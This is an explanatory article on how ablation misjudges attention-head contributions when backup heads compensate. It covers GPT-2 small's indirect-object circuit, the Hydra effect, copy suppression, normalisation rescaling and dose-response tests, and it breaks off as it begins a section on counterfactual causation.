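# Measuring what an attention head contributes when backup heads can replace it

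## Attention heads, ablation and the backup heads of GPT-2 small

An attention head is one of the parallel units in each layer of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 144 heads, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network by how its parts work, so they want to know what a given head contributes to a given behaviour. Their standard test is ablation, in which they replace the head's output with something uninformative, run the model again and see how much worse it does.

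When an important head is ablated, heads in later layers may change their outputs enough that the model's answer barely changes. Any downstream change that offsets part of the damage is called self-repair. Backup heads are heads that contribute more once the primary heads, which normally do the job, are removed. Judging importance by the damage from ablation therefore underrates the primary heads. It probably misses the backup heads too, because they contribute little while the primary heads are intact.

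The best-documented case of backup heads comes from GPT-2 small on a task about two people's names. The model has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Researchers still use it to study this question because its heads have been examined by hand on this task and labelled by function.

### What a head writes

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token position the model holds a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer then reads the vector and adds the result of its computation to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out this description, which later work on attention heads has largely adopted.

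An attention head first assigns weights, which sum to one, to the current and earlier positions. It then combines the information at those positions according to the weights, passes it through a fixed matrix, and adds the resulting vector, called the head's write, to the stream at its own position. Each layer also contains an MLP, which processes each position separately and also writes to the stream. After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the stream to a standard size, and a final matrix, the unembedding, turns it into one score per word in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

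The final vector is a sum of writes, so each logit is also a sum once the normalisation scale is known, with one term per head plus terms for the MLPs and the rest. All heads in a layer read the stream before any of them writes to it, so removing a head can affect heads in later layers but not the other heads in its own layer. Researchers refer to heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

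A circuit is a subset of a model's components claimed to carry out a given behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treated the model as a graph, with heads and other components as nodes and their interactions as edges, and defined a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. To run a circuit by itself, they ablated everything outside it. The circuit they found has 26 heads.

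### The task and its score

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule for solving the task is to list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

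LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

With nothing ablated, the model's logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size means odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names, and the model gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time. Its average probability for that name was only 49%, because words other than the two names take up the remainder. The logit difference doesn't measure the probability of those other words, so a head that promotes names in general, raising the logits of Mary and John equally, adds nothing to it.

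### What to put in a head's place

Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the head's average output over a set of sentences. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on a different, randomly chosen input.

Replacing a head's output with zero is the easiest option but has the weakest justification. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls mean ablation slightly more principled because an activation of zero has no special meaning. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used means instead. They note that later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, so removing it can cause damage unrelated to the information the head carries.

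Replacing a head's output with its mean over a set of reference sentences removes whatever varies across those sentences and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of sentences determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues used sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer. They averaged separately for each template to keep the grammar intact. After this ablation, the output of a name-copying head still contains the information that a name belongs in that position, but not which name.

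*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) prefers resampling because replacing activations with zeros or averages can push the model into states it would never reach on real text. However, a swap between two inputs cannot reveal anything the inputs share. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of swapping between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, which finds the components that distinguish the two but misses a component that only represents that the answer is a political leader.

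Resample ablation is one use of a more general tool, activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on one input and inserts, at a chosen place, a value recorded on another. Usage varies here. Some authors count zero and mean ablation as patching too, while *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, keeps ablation apart as outright removal. Little depends on the word. A good deal depends on how much signal each replacement removes, and Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to put a number on that. Let a be the value of some activation on a sentence and a′ its value on a partner sentence with the opposite answer. Write m for the midpoint of the two and Δ for a′ − a. Overwriting the activation with a value v then gives a dose of

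λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of λ = 1 is the intact model, λ = 0 leaves no information about which answer is right, and λ = −1 is a full swap to the opposite answer. In a hypothetical case where a = 4 and a′ = −2, zero ablation gives λ = −1/3, slightly past neutral. If instead a = 6 and a′ = 2, it gives λ = −2, well beyond a full swap. The same ablation can therefore erase the signal on one sentence and invert it on another, so two teams that both report "removing" the same heads may have done different things to the model.

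### Direct effect and total effect

Write LD(A) for the average logit difference when the heads in a set A are ablated, and LD(∅) for the intact model. The total effect of a head h is the loss from ablating it while everything downstream is free to react:

TE(h) = LD(∅) − LD({h})

The direct effect counts only what the head adds to the output through its own write:

DE(h) = w(h) · [U(Mary) − U(John)]

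Here w(h) is the head's output at the last position, with the final normalisation's scaling applied, and U(Mary) and U(John) are the vectors that the unembedding uses to score the two names. The dot product is large when the head writes in the direction that separates Mary from John. This method is called direct logit attribution, and it requires no ablation.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by attribution scores but does not assume that the scores add up to the effect of a real intervention, since the final normalisation and the interactions between components can be nonlinear. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the readout also gets worse further from the output, which they think explains why every compensating component found so far is in a late layer.

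The direct and total effects sometimes agree. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of heads that continue ordered sequences, measured the direct effect by subtracting a head's output from the residual stream at the end of the model and adding its ablated output. With resampled values, the figure for successorship was 33% by direct effect and 30% by total effect, and both measures led to the same conclusions.

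They separate when other heads react, and simple bookkeeping shows by how much. Within any single run, the logit difference equals the sum of all the heads' direct effects plus a remainder R from the MLPs, the embeddings and constant terms. Take the intact run, subtract the run with h set to zero, and the result is:

TE(h) = DE(h) − (rise in the other heads' direct effects) − (rise in R)

The same holds for a set of heads ablated together. The direct effect can therefore be large while the total effect is near zero, if the other components' contributions rise by about as much as the ablation removed. Conversely, a head that writes nothing about either name and only influences where later heads attend has almost no direct effect but may have a large total effect.

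Wang and colleagues measured direct effects with a method of their own, path patching, which isolates one route through the network. For the route from a head h to the logits it goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three random names, and record all activations in both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again with every head frozen at its original output, except h, which gets its output from the random-name version. MLPs and normalisation steps recompute as usual.
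3. Save the final state of the residual stream from that run and read the logits from it. The change in logit difference is the effect of h on the output with no other head passing it on.

In the general method, routes that end at another head instead of at the logits require a further step. The researcher inserts the saved input at that head and runs the model from there. Because the MLPs recompute, path patching also counts influence that travels from h through an MLP, which direct logit attribution leaves out. Researchers call both measurements the direct effect, but their values are not interchangeable.

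### Who does what in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They applied path patching to the route from each head to the logits, and only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, increased the logit difference. From the last position of the sentence, these heads attend mostly to "Mary" (average attention weight 0.59), and they copy what they attend to.

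To check the copying, the researchers took the model's internal representation of a name, passed it through each head's fixed matrix and then the unembedding, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring words. It was more than 95% of the time for the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The three heads are therefore called name movers, and they are the primary heads of this report.

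Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, had a large effect in the opposite direction. They also attend to names, but their output lowers the score of the name they attend to, and so of the right answer. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce its training loss when it is wrong. In the intact model they cancel part of what the name movers contribute, so the right answer's score would rise if they stopped.

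The name movers receive information about which name to copy from the S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (the S stands for subject, here John). These heads attend from the last position to the second "John" and write a signal that reduces the name movers' attention to John. Part of the signal concerns the name itself, and a larger part concerns its position in the sentence. The researchers tested this by substituting S-inhibition outputs from sentences in which both parts pointed to the wrong person. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favored John over Mary by about as much as it had favored Mary over John. Earlier in the model, smaller groups of heads detect that "John" has occurred before and pass this information to the S-inhibition heads.

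### How the backup heads came to light

Most roles in the circuit had several near-identical heads, so Wang and colleagues wondered whether they had missed some copies. To check, they mean-ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although direct effect had identified these as the heads that produced the answer and the model should have failed without them.

They then repeated the path patching in the damaged model. Heads near the output that had contributed slightly before the knockout were now the main contributors. The negative name movers had become less negative, and one of them, 10.7, now pushed the logit difference up.

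The label "backup name mover" comes from this second round of path patching. The paper's main text describes the eight backups as the heads with the highest direct influence after the knockout. The appendix adds that the heads with a positive influence after the knockout included some S-inhibition heads, which already had a label. Of the rest, the researchers say they "arbitrarily" kept those whose effect exceeded 2%. A backup name mover is therefore a head that raised the logit difference by more than 2% after this knockout on this task and did not already belong to another group. The selection method matters because much of the later work treats the list as ground truth.

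The eight are a mixed lot. The researchers looked at how each one behaves in the intact model:

- 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 resemble the name movers, in where they attend and in what they write.
- 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to Mary and to the first "John", and write both names. Such a head can write a great deal and still add next to nothing to the difference between the two.
- 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and writes John, which is the wrong answer.
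- 9.7 attends to the second "John". The main text has it copying that name, while the appendix has it writing negatively.

Wang and colleagues did not investigate this variety further. They note that these heads are individually the least important in the circuit, and that the exact choice of backups has little effect on the circuit's behavior.

Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in layer 9, alongside name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and before the third, 10.0, so knocking out the name movers can't change their outputs. If their measured effect grew after the knockout, the growth came from what later MLPs or the final rescaling did with those unchanged outputs. The four backups in layer 10 can change in response to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not of 10.0, and only 11.2 and 11.9 come after all three. The description "heads that switch on when the name movers fail" therefore fits at most six of the eight backup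 heads.

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that models might have backup heads because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. They left both the reason and the mechanism open, and later findings in models trained without dropout have weakened the hypothesis.

### Where the lost contribution went

A drop of 5% shows that something compensated, but not how much of the compensation came from each part of the model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in an appendix to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a preprint mainly about a new score for finding backup heads. They removed the same three name movers and added up the direct effects of three groups of heads before and after. The figures below come from this paper alone.

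Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, whereas the 2022 study used mean ablation. They also built their prompts on a single pattern, "When A and B went to the place, B gave an object to", and averaged over four random samples of prompts. The intact model has a logit difference of 2.57 on these prompts, compared with 3.56 on the original sentences. Both were measured without ablation, so the gap presumably comes from the sentences. Ablating the three name movers lowers the logit difference to 2.29, a loss of 0.28, or 11%. That is about double the 5% loss in the original study, but both the sentences and the ablation value changed, so it is unclear which is responsible. As in the original study, most of the logit difference remains.

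In the table below, the row for everything else is the logit difference minus the heads' total. Some sums are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three primary heads | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight labelled backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Everything else (MLPs, embeddings, constants) | +0.26 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
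| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The three name movers have a direct effect of 2.52 (first row) and a total effect of 0.28 (last row). In the intact model, their own outputs account for nearly the whole logit difference, but removing them lowers it by only 0.28 because other heads make up roughly 90% of the loss.

On the preprint's own figures, the eight documented backup heads account for about half of the compensation, although its introduction attributes the compensation to them. These eight rise by a total of 1.11, and 133 other heads rise by a total of 1.16. Most of these sums vary by around 0.15 between prompt samples, so the two amounts are indistinguishable.

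The labels are still useful. The rise averages 0.14 per labelled backup and less than 0.01 per other head, so a head on the list is a much better guess than one picked at random. But the rise is unlikely to be spread evenly. The 133 other heads include the S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers. The negative name movers are the most likely source of a large share, because the group's total starts below zero. Path patching had already shown in 2022 that one of them, 10.7, changes sign. Gong and colleagues also find that 10.7 is repeatedly among the top eight heads when ranked by how much their direct effect rises after the removal. They do not divide the 1.16 among individual heads, so it is unknown how much of it comes from the negative name movers becoming less negative.

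A head that stops lowering Mary's logit increases the logit difference as much as one that starts raising that logit, but only the second takes over the name movers' function when they are ablated. This affects what counts as a "backup". The sum of direct effects does not distinguish the two kinds of head, and a method that looks for replacements could reasonably find one kind and not the other.

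The effect is also visible in a single head, 10.6, which is one of the four backups that resemble name movers. Even in the intact model, it attends to "Mary" from the last position with a weight of 0.29. Its direct effect in the intact model is only +0.07, less than 3% of the logit difference, so a researcher examining the heads one by one would have little reason to investigate it. After the name movers are removed, its direct effect rises to +0.21, while that of a randomly chosen comparison head stays near zero, at +0.01. The average direct effects of all eight backups before and after the removal are also +0.07 and +0.21.

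The measured contribution of head 10.6 is 0.07 when the name movers are working and 0.21 without them. The contribution of the name movers is 2.52 or 0.28, depending on whether the rest of the model is allowed to change in response. All four numbers are correct measurements of the same network on the same sentences, so what a head contributes depends on what it is compared with.

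## Where the compensation comes from

After an ablation, other heads' contributions can rise for different reasons. A later head may take over the ablated component's job, a component that was lowering the right answer's score may lower it less, or the final normalisation may amplify what remains. Researchers found these mechanisms between 2022 and 2024, mostly by ablating components and looking for what changed. A preprint from October 2026 disputes that compensation requires anything to switch on.

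### Whole layers: the Hydra effect

The IOI backup heads were the first known case of self-repair, and at the time they could have been peculiar to one small model on one artificial task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual recall prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

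They ablated one layer at a time, either all of its attention heads or its MLP, by replacing the output at the last position with values from 15 other prompts. For each layer, they compared the direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top-ranked token. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been larger, because ablating a layer removes its output and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. Outside the late layers, the two measures were only weakly correlated.

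To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recomputed the direct effect of every later layer after each ablation. In their worked examples, one later attention layer (layer 20) contributed much more after an earlier one was ablated, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The late MLPs, which lowered the leading token's score in the intact model, lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was ablated. McGrath and colleagues call this lowering "erasure".

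A toy network shows how the two responses differ. An input u sets an internal variable x = u, the output is y = x + f(x, u), and an ablation sets x to 0. Two choices of f leave y unchanged by the ablation:

- **Erasure:** f = −x. The second component cancels whatever the first one writes, so y is 0 with or without the ablation.
- **Self-repair in the strict sense:** f = 0 when x = u, and f = u otherwise. The second component steps in only when the first fails, so y is u with or without the ablation.

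The total effect of x is zero in both networks, but only the second has a spare part.

In the Chinchilla model, compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where larger contributions from later attention layers and weaker erasure by MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit. On average, repair was incomplete at every layer after the 13th of 32. The Hydra effect was most regular at layer 23, where compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes. Nearly all of the response at that layer came from MLPs erasing less, with hardly any growth in other attention heads.

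The model was trained without dropout, which shows that a network can develop self-repair without it. McGrath and colleagues write that this disproves Wang and colleagues' suggestion that dropout produces backup heads, but dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2 small. They propose instead that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would reward a network for tolerating failures. They call this a conjecture, and it is still unconfirmed.

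### Copy suppression: an opponent that lets up

GPT-2 small has erasing components too, and some of them are attention heads. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what head 10.7 does. This is one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. They studied it on a large sample of web text resembling the model's training data, and found the same sequence in most of the cases where the head mattered:

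1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they favour "love".
2. Head 10.7 detects this prediction in the residual stream and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except this behaviour, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. Head 10.7 therefore suppresses copying in general. This improves predictions on most text, and it looks harmful on the IOI task only because the copied name there is always the right answer.

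The same three steps explain why the head compensates. In the intact model, the name movers predict "Mary", a name that occurs earlier in the sentence, so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. Removing the name movers weakens this prediction, so 10.7 attends less to "Mary" and subtracts less from its logit, which offsets part of the damage. The head performs its usual computation on a different input rather than taking over the name movers' function.

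To measure how much this matters, McDougall and colleagues compared the contribution of every downstream head before and after ablating the name movers. (They mention all three name movers in the text, but only the two in layer 9 in a figure caption.) The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total rise in contribution.

The 39% figure helps explain compensation that Gong and colleagues left unexplained. They report that the heads' contributions rise by 2.27 in total, of which 1.16 comes from heads outside the list of eight backups. If the negative name movers also supplied 39% of this total, they would account for about 0.89 of the 1.16, or three quarters. The two studies use different ablations, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that most of the compensation from unlisted heads is reduced suppression by the negative name movers.

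McDougall and colleagues found from the heads' weights that backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, whereas negative heads attend more. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it more, while the negative heads attend less to it and suppress it less. Each change increases the logit difference.

It is less clear what backup heads respond to when the name movers are missing. Most must be responding to something the name movers write other than the part that raises Mary's logit, because their contribution hardly changed when McDougall and colleagues removed only that part from the signal reaching the downstream heads' attention. Even for the negative heads, the logit-raising part was only some of the explanation.

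The suppressing heads also repair one another. When head 10.7 is missing, the prediction it would have suppressed reaches head 11.10 at full strength, and 11.10 suppresses it more. Here self-repair hides the importance of a head that suppresses the answer. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout, which is further evidence that dropout is not necessary.

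### Single heads on ordinary text

The Hydra study had ablated entire layers on factual prompts, and the IOI work concerned a single sentence pattern. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether individual heads are repaired on text of all kinds. Their main experiment used Pythia-1B and a million tokens of its own training data, and they repeated it on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

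self-repair = (change in the right token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair, particularly on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Repair was usually incomplete, leaving a small but noticeable loss, and it varied widely between tokens. The same head could show almost no repair on one token, while on another the repair could exceed the head's original contribution, so that the model did better without it. For one head in Pythia-410M with a sizeable direct effect, the size of that effect had no clear relation to what happened after ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

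#### Rescaling

In several Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so only the final normalisation (LayerNorm) comes after a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair there too, which means LayerNorm must be causing it.

LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the length of the vector. If an ablation shortens the vector, the divisor falls to a smaller value S′, and everything still in the stream gets a boost of r = S/S′. With the rest of the model held fixed, the change in the right token's logit is

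Δlogit = (r − 1) · logit + r · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect before rescaling. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and r is only 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50. More than half of the loss has disappeared although no other component has changed its output.

Ablation tends to shorten the stream because a head that strongly predicts a token usually writes in a similar direction to other components that predict it. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, r was above 1 for 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the stream most, or freezing the normalisation at its original value.

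They estimate the repair that comes from rescaling at about 30%, but they define this figure in two ways. In the introduction and discussion, it is a share of the self-repair, while in the derivation it is a share of the head's direct effect, with each token's value capped between 0 and 100%. They warn that the figure indicates only that the mechanism matters, and it should not be treated as a constant in other settings.

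Rescaling by the final normalisation cannot by itself explain the compensation on the IOI task. On the prompts of Gong and colleagues, the name movers' writes supply 2.52 of a logit difference of 2.57. With everything else frozen, removing them leaves 0.05 for the normalisation to amplify. Even if the rescaling factor r were 2, the result would be 0.10, whereas the model keeps 2.29. Rescaling has a large effect on a single logit that many components support, but very little on a difference between two logits that comes almost entirely from the ablated heads. It can only help here by amplifying contributions that have already grown for some other reason.

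#### Neurons that erase less

Rushing and Nanda also traced the erasure in late MLPs to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron that depends on it subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the self-repair is 0.7. They call this anti-erasure. Copy suppression works the same way, with an attention head in place of the neuron.

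One test used a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M and the tokens on which that MLP compensated most. The neuron that compensated most on a given token usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the head was ablated. A few neurons often account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the single neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

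The neurons that compensate most differ from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons shift slightly, some adding to the repair and some reducing it, and their changes largely cancel. The largest helpful changes alone can easily add up to more than 100% of the total repair.

#### A job that still needs doing

Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative account of the backup heads. They propose that many components work by successive correction, with each layer improving a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. On this view, earlier layers write a signal that a name needs copying, and the name movers respond to the signal and remove it. If the name movers are missing, the signal persists into later layers, where other heads that can copy names respond to it.

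Two observations fit this account. On a broader range of text, the backup name movers copy names even without ablation. And when Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names. "Backup" would then describe a head's position on this task, where earlier heads copy the name first, rather than a dedicated function. The account would also explain why the logit-raising part of the name movers' output matters so little to the backup heads, since they could be responding to a separate signal. But Rushing and Nanda note that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't appear to be repaired, so successive correction cannot describe the whole model.

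### Compensation without a switch

By 2024, the literature had several mechanisms and no common rule. Ahmad and colleagues argue for a common rule in which the components that seem to compensate are already coupled to the ablated component in the intact model, and ablation merely reveals the coupling. They point out that a single ablation cannot test this, because it gives only one measurement with the component and one without. Two measurements cannot distinguish a head that switches on from one that responds in proportion.

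They therefore vary the signal gradually, moving the dose λ from 1 (the intact model) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the opposite answer). They predict that the contribution E of a downstream unit r follows a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

The term own_r is the part of the unit's contribution that is unrelated to the dosed component, and the slope γ_r is the strength of the coupling. The researchers call a unit with negative γ_r a counterweight, because it contributes more as the signal disappears, and a unit with positive γ_r a relay, because it passes the signal on. The contribution of a unit that switches on only after a failure would instead stay flat as λ falls and then rise abruptly.

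Ahmad and colleagues ran their main test on four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families), which had to classify statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect that separates true statements from false ones. The researchers set these core neurons to a series of doses. To measure a downstream unit's contribution at each dose, they replaced its activation with the one from a partner statement with the opposite answer, at the matching dose, and recorded how far the model's preference for the right verdict fell. They had chosen the downstream units beforehand from the weights alone, picking those whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood.

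Of 81 downstream units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at ½ and −½, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. The slopes were larger for units whose input weights align with what the core neurons write, as expected if the coupling is a fixed property of the network.

The evidence supports a gradual response more strongly than a linear one. The test doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve should predict them well, and a parabola predicted them about six times better than the line by the researchers' own error measure. However, the curvature was small and hardly changed the slopes. Beyond λ = −1, the response levels off and the law fails for most units. Ahmad and colleagues also say they have not ruled out real switching elsewhere, in which a component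 with almost no coupling in the intact model becomes active only under ablation.

#### The same test on the IOI heads

The claim bears most directly on backup heads in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 small. They dosed name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together, using 300 pairs of sentences with the two names swapped, and measured the ten circuit heads in layers 10 and 11.

| Head | Role | Slope γ |
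|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | Backup according to Ahmad and colleagues, but not one of the eight from 2022 | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 (not reliably different from zero) |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 (not reliably different from zero) |
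| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 (not reliably different from zero) |

Seven of the ten heads follow the law, and all seven are counterweights. The slope of head 10.7 is more than twice the combined slope of the other nine, which is consistent with the copy-suppression account. Head 11.10's response was curved at first. When the researchers dosed 10.7 along with the name movers, it became straight and almost four times as steep, because 10.7 had been absorbing most of the change before it reached 11.10. Unexpectedly, head 10.0, a primary head, also contributes more when the other two name movers lose their signal, so the line between primary and backup heads is not sharp.

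A "counterweight" has a negative slope, but it doesn't necessarily oppose the answer. Its contribution in the intact model is own_r + γ_r, which can be positive even when γ_r is negative. For example, one unit in the Mistral model has an own term of +0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it supports the right verdict by +0.22 in the intact model and by +0.30 at a dose of zero. A backup head that copies "Mary" a little at first and more after the removal would also have a negative slope. Almost any head that compensates smoothly counts as a counterweight by this definition. The IOI result is therefore good evidence that the response is gradual, but it doesn't show that backup heads oppose the answer.

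The results for 10.6 are also hard to reconcile with those of Gong and colleagues, who found that its direct effect triples after zero ablation of the name movers. In the dose experiment, its direct effect barely changes. The different interventions may explain this. A dose changes which name the name movers copy, but at every dose they still copy one of the two names in the sentence or a blend of them. Zero ablation stops the copying. If backup heads respond to a name that still needs copying, as Rushing and Nanda suggest, zero ablation would trigger them and the dose experiment might not. The discrepancy may also arise because the two papers measure contributions differently. Ahmad and colleagues report that all ten heads pass their test under another convention for the reference value, so the result for the weakest heads depends on which convention is used.

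The choice of intervention also explains an apparent conflict over rescaling. For the three units they audited, in three of the four models, Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to normalisation, far below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda report. But Ahmad and colleagues swapped signals instead of deleting them, so there was little to make the residual stream shrink. They note that a study using deletion would still need to control for rescaling.

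### Do backup heads wake up?

Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant components that become active when the name movers are removed. Two of their experiments are relevant to this description, and the results below come only from their preprint.

The researchers first tested whether rescaling by normalisation creates the appearance of backup heads. Their method ranks heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows once the primary heads are gone. With normalisation left unchanged, this ranking has a ROC-AUC of 0.941, so it places a random labelled backup above a random other head 94.1% of the time (chance is 50%). They then repeated the ablations with every normalisation divisor frozen at its value in the intact model, and the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983. The labelled backups kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effect, while the average growth for the other heads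 fell below zero.

So most of the growth in backup heads is not an artefact of normalisation. Rescaling added spurious growth to unrelated heads, so removing the rescaling made the backup heads easier to identify. The 80% refers to growth in the size of a head's effect on the whole output distribution, so the remaining 20% does not estimate how much of the lost logit difference rescaling restores.

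In the other experiment they removed the name movers progressively. The activity of the labelled backups increased as more name movers were removed, while that of matched random heads stayed flat. Gong and colleagues call this a graded response, and it rules out a single mechanism that activates only when the last name mover is removed. The result is equally consistent with the standing coupling of Ahmad and colleagues. With only three name movers there are few steps to observe, and an average over eight heads can rise smoothly even if each head switches abruptly at a different point. The layout of the network also makes a gradual rise more likely, since the backup heads in layer 10 cannot respond to the loss of head 10.0, which is in the same layer.

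The two 2026 papers therefore disagree less than their terms suggest. The labelled backups as a group already make a small positive contribution in the intact model, so "dormant" is too strong and "opposition" is wrong. The experiments support the view that these heads contribute more as the name movers contribute less. It is still unknown whether some heads have no measurable coupling until the damage is severe. Shrinking the name movers' entire output in many small steps, while tracking each backup head separately, would test this more directly than swapping names or removing whole heads.

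### What each source implies for credit

A substitute head, a weakened opponent and a rescaled signal can all produce the same ablation result. Suppose head P adds 0.5 to a logit of 15, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.21, as in the rescaling example. The table shows three invented networks in which this happens. In the first, a substitute contributes nothing until P is ablated and then adds 0.29. In the second, an opponent subtracts 0.29 as long as P is active. In the third, no other head responds, but the normalisation amplifies the remaining 14.5 by 2%, which adds 0.29.

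| Source of repair | P ablated | P ablated, normalisation frozen | Other head ablated | Both heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | 14.79 | 14.79 | 15.00 | 14.50 |
| Opponent | 14.79 | 14.79 | 15.29 | 14.79 |
| Rescaling | 14.79 | 14.50 | no such head | no such head |

When a substitute head exists, the total effect of 0.21 understates what P does. P supplies 0.5 in the intact model, and the small loss shows only that the model can get most of that elsewhere. The substitute deserves some credit as well, even though ablating it alone changes nothing, because the full loss appears only when both heads are ablated.

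With an opponent, 0.21 is a fair measure of what P contributes. P writes 0.5 and causes the opponent to remove 0.29, so the intact model gains only 0.21 from having P. The direct effect of 0.5 is misleading because it includes the part that a later component always removes. The opponent never supplies the answer, but a method that ranks heads by how much their contribution rises after an ablation will give it a high score.

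When the compensation comes from rescaling, no other head is responsible for it. The missing 0.29 arises because the ablation changed the length of the residual stream, and a researcher can recover it by freezing the normalisation or choosing a replacement value that changes the length less.

The IOI task combines the first two cases. On the prompts of Gong and colleagues, the name movers have a direct effect of 2.52 and a total effect of 0.28. If ablating them reduces the negative name movers' suppression by about 0.89, as the 39% share would imply, then the name movers add roughly 2.52 − 0.89 = 1.63 to the intact model after subtracting the suppression they cause. This estimate is rough because it applies a percentage from one study to another study's results. Most of the difference between 1.63 and 0.28 comes from heads that can replace the name movers, and ablation results alone cannot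 determine how to divide credit between a head and its replacements.

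## What theory says about dividing credit among heads that can replace each other

Ablation applies an old test for causes, which is to remove something and see whether the result still happens. Philosophers have long known that this test fails when something else is ready to produce the same result, as backup heads are.

### The counterfactual test and where it fails

In David Lewis's 1973 theory of causation, which builds on an idea David Hume stated in 1748, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have happened given C and would not have happened without C. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers assume this theory whenever they change a component and watch the output.

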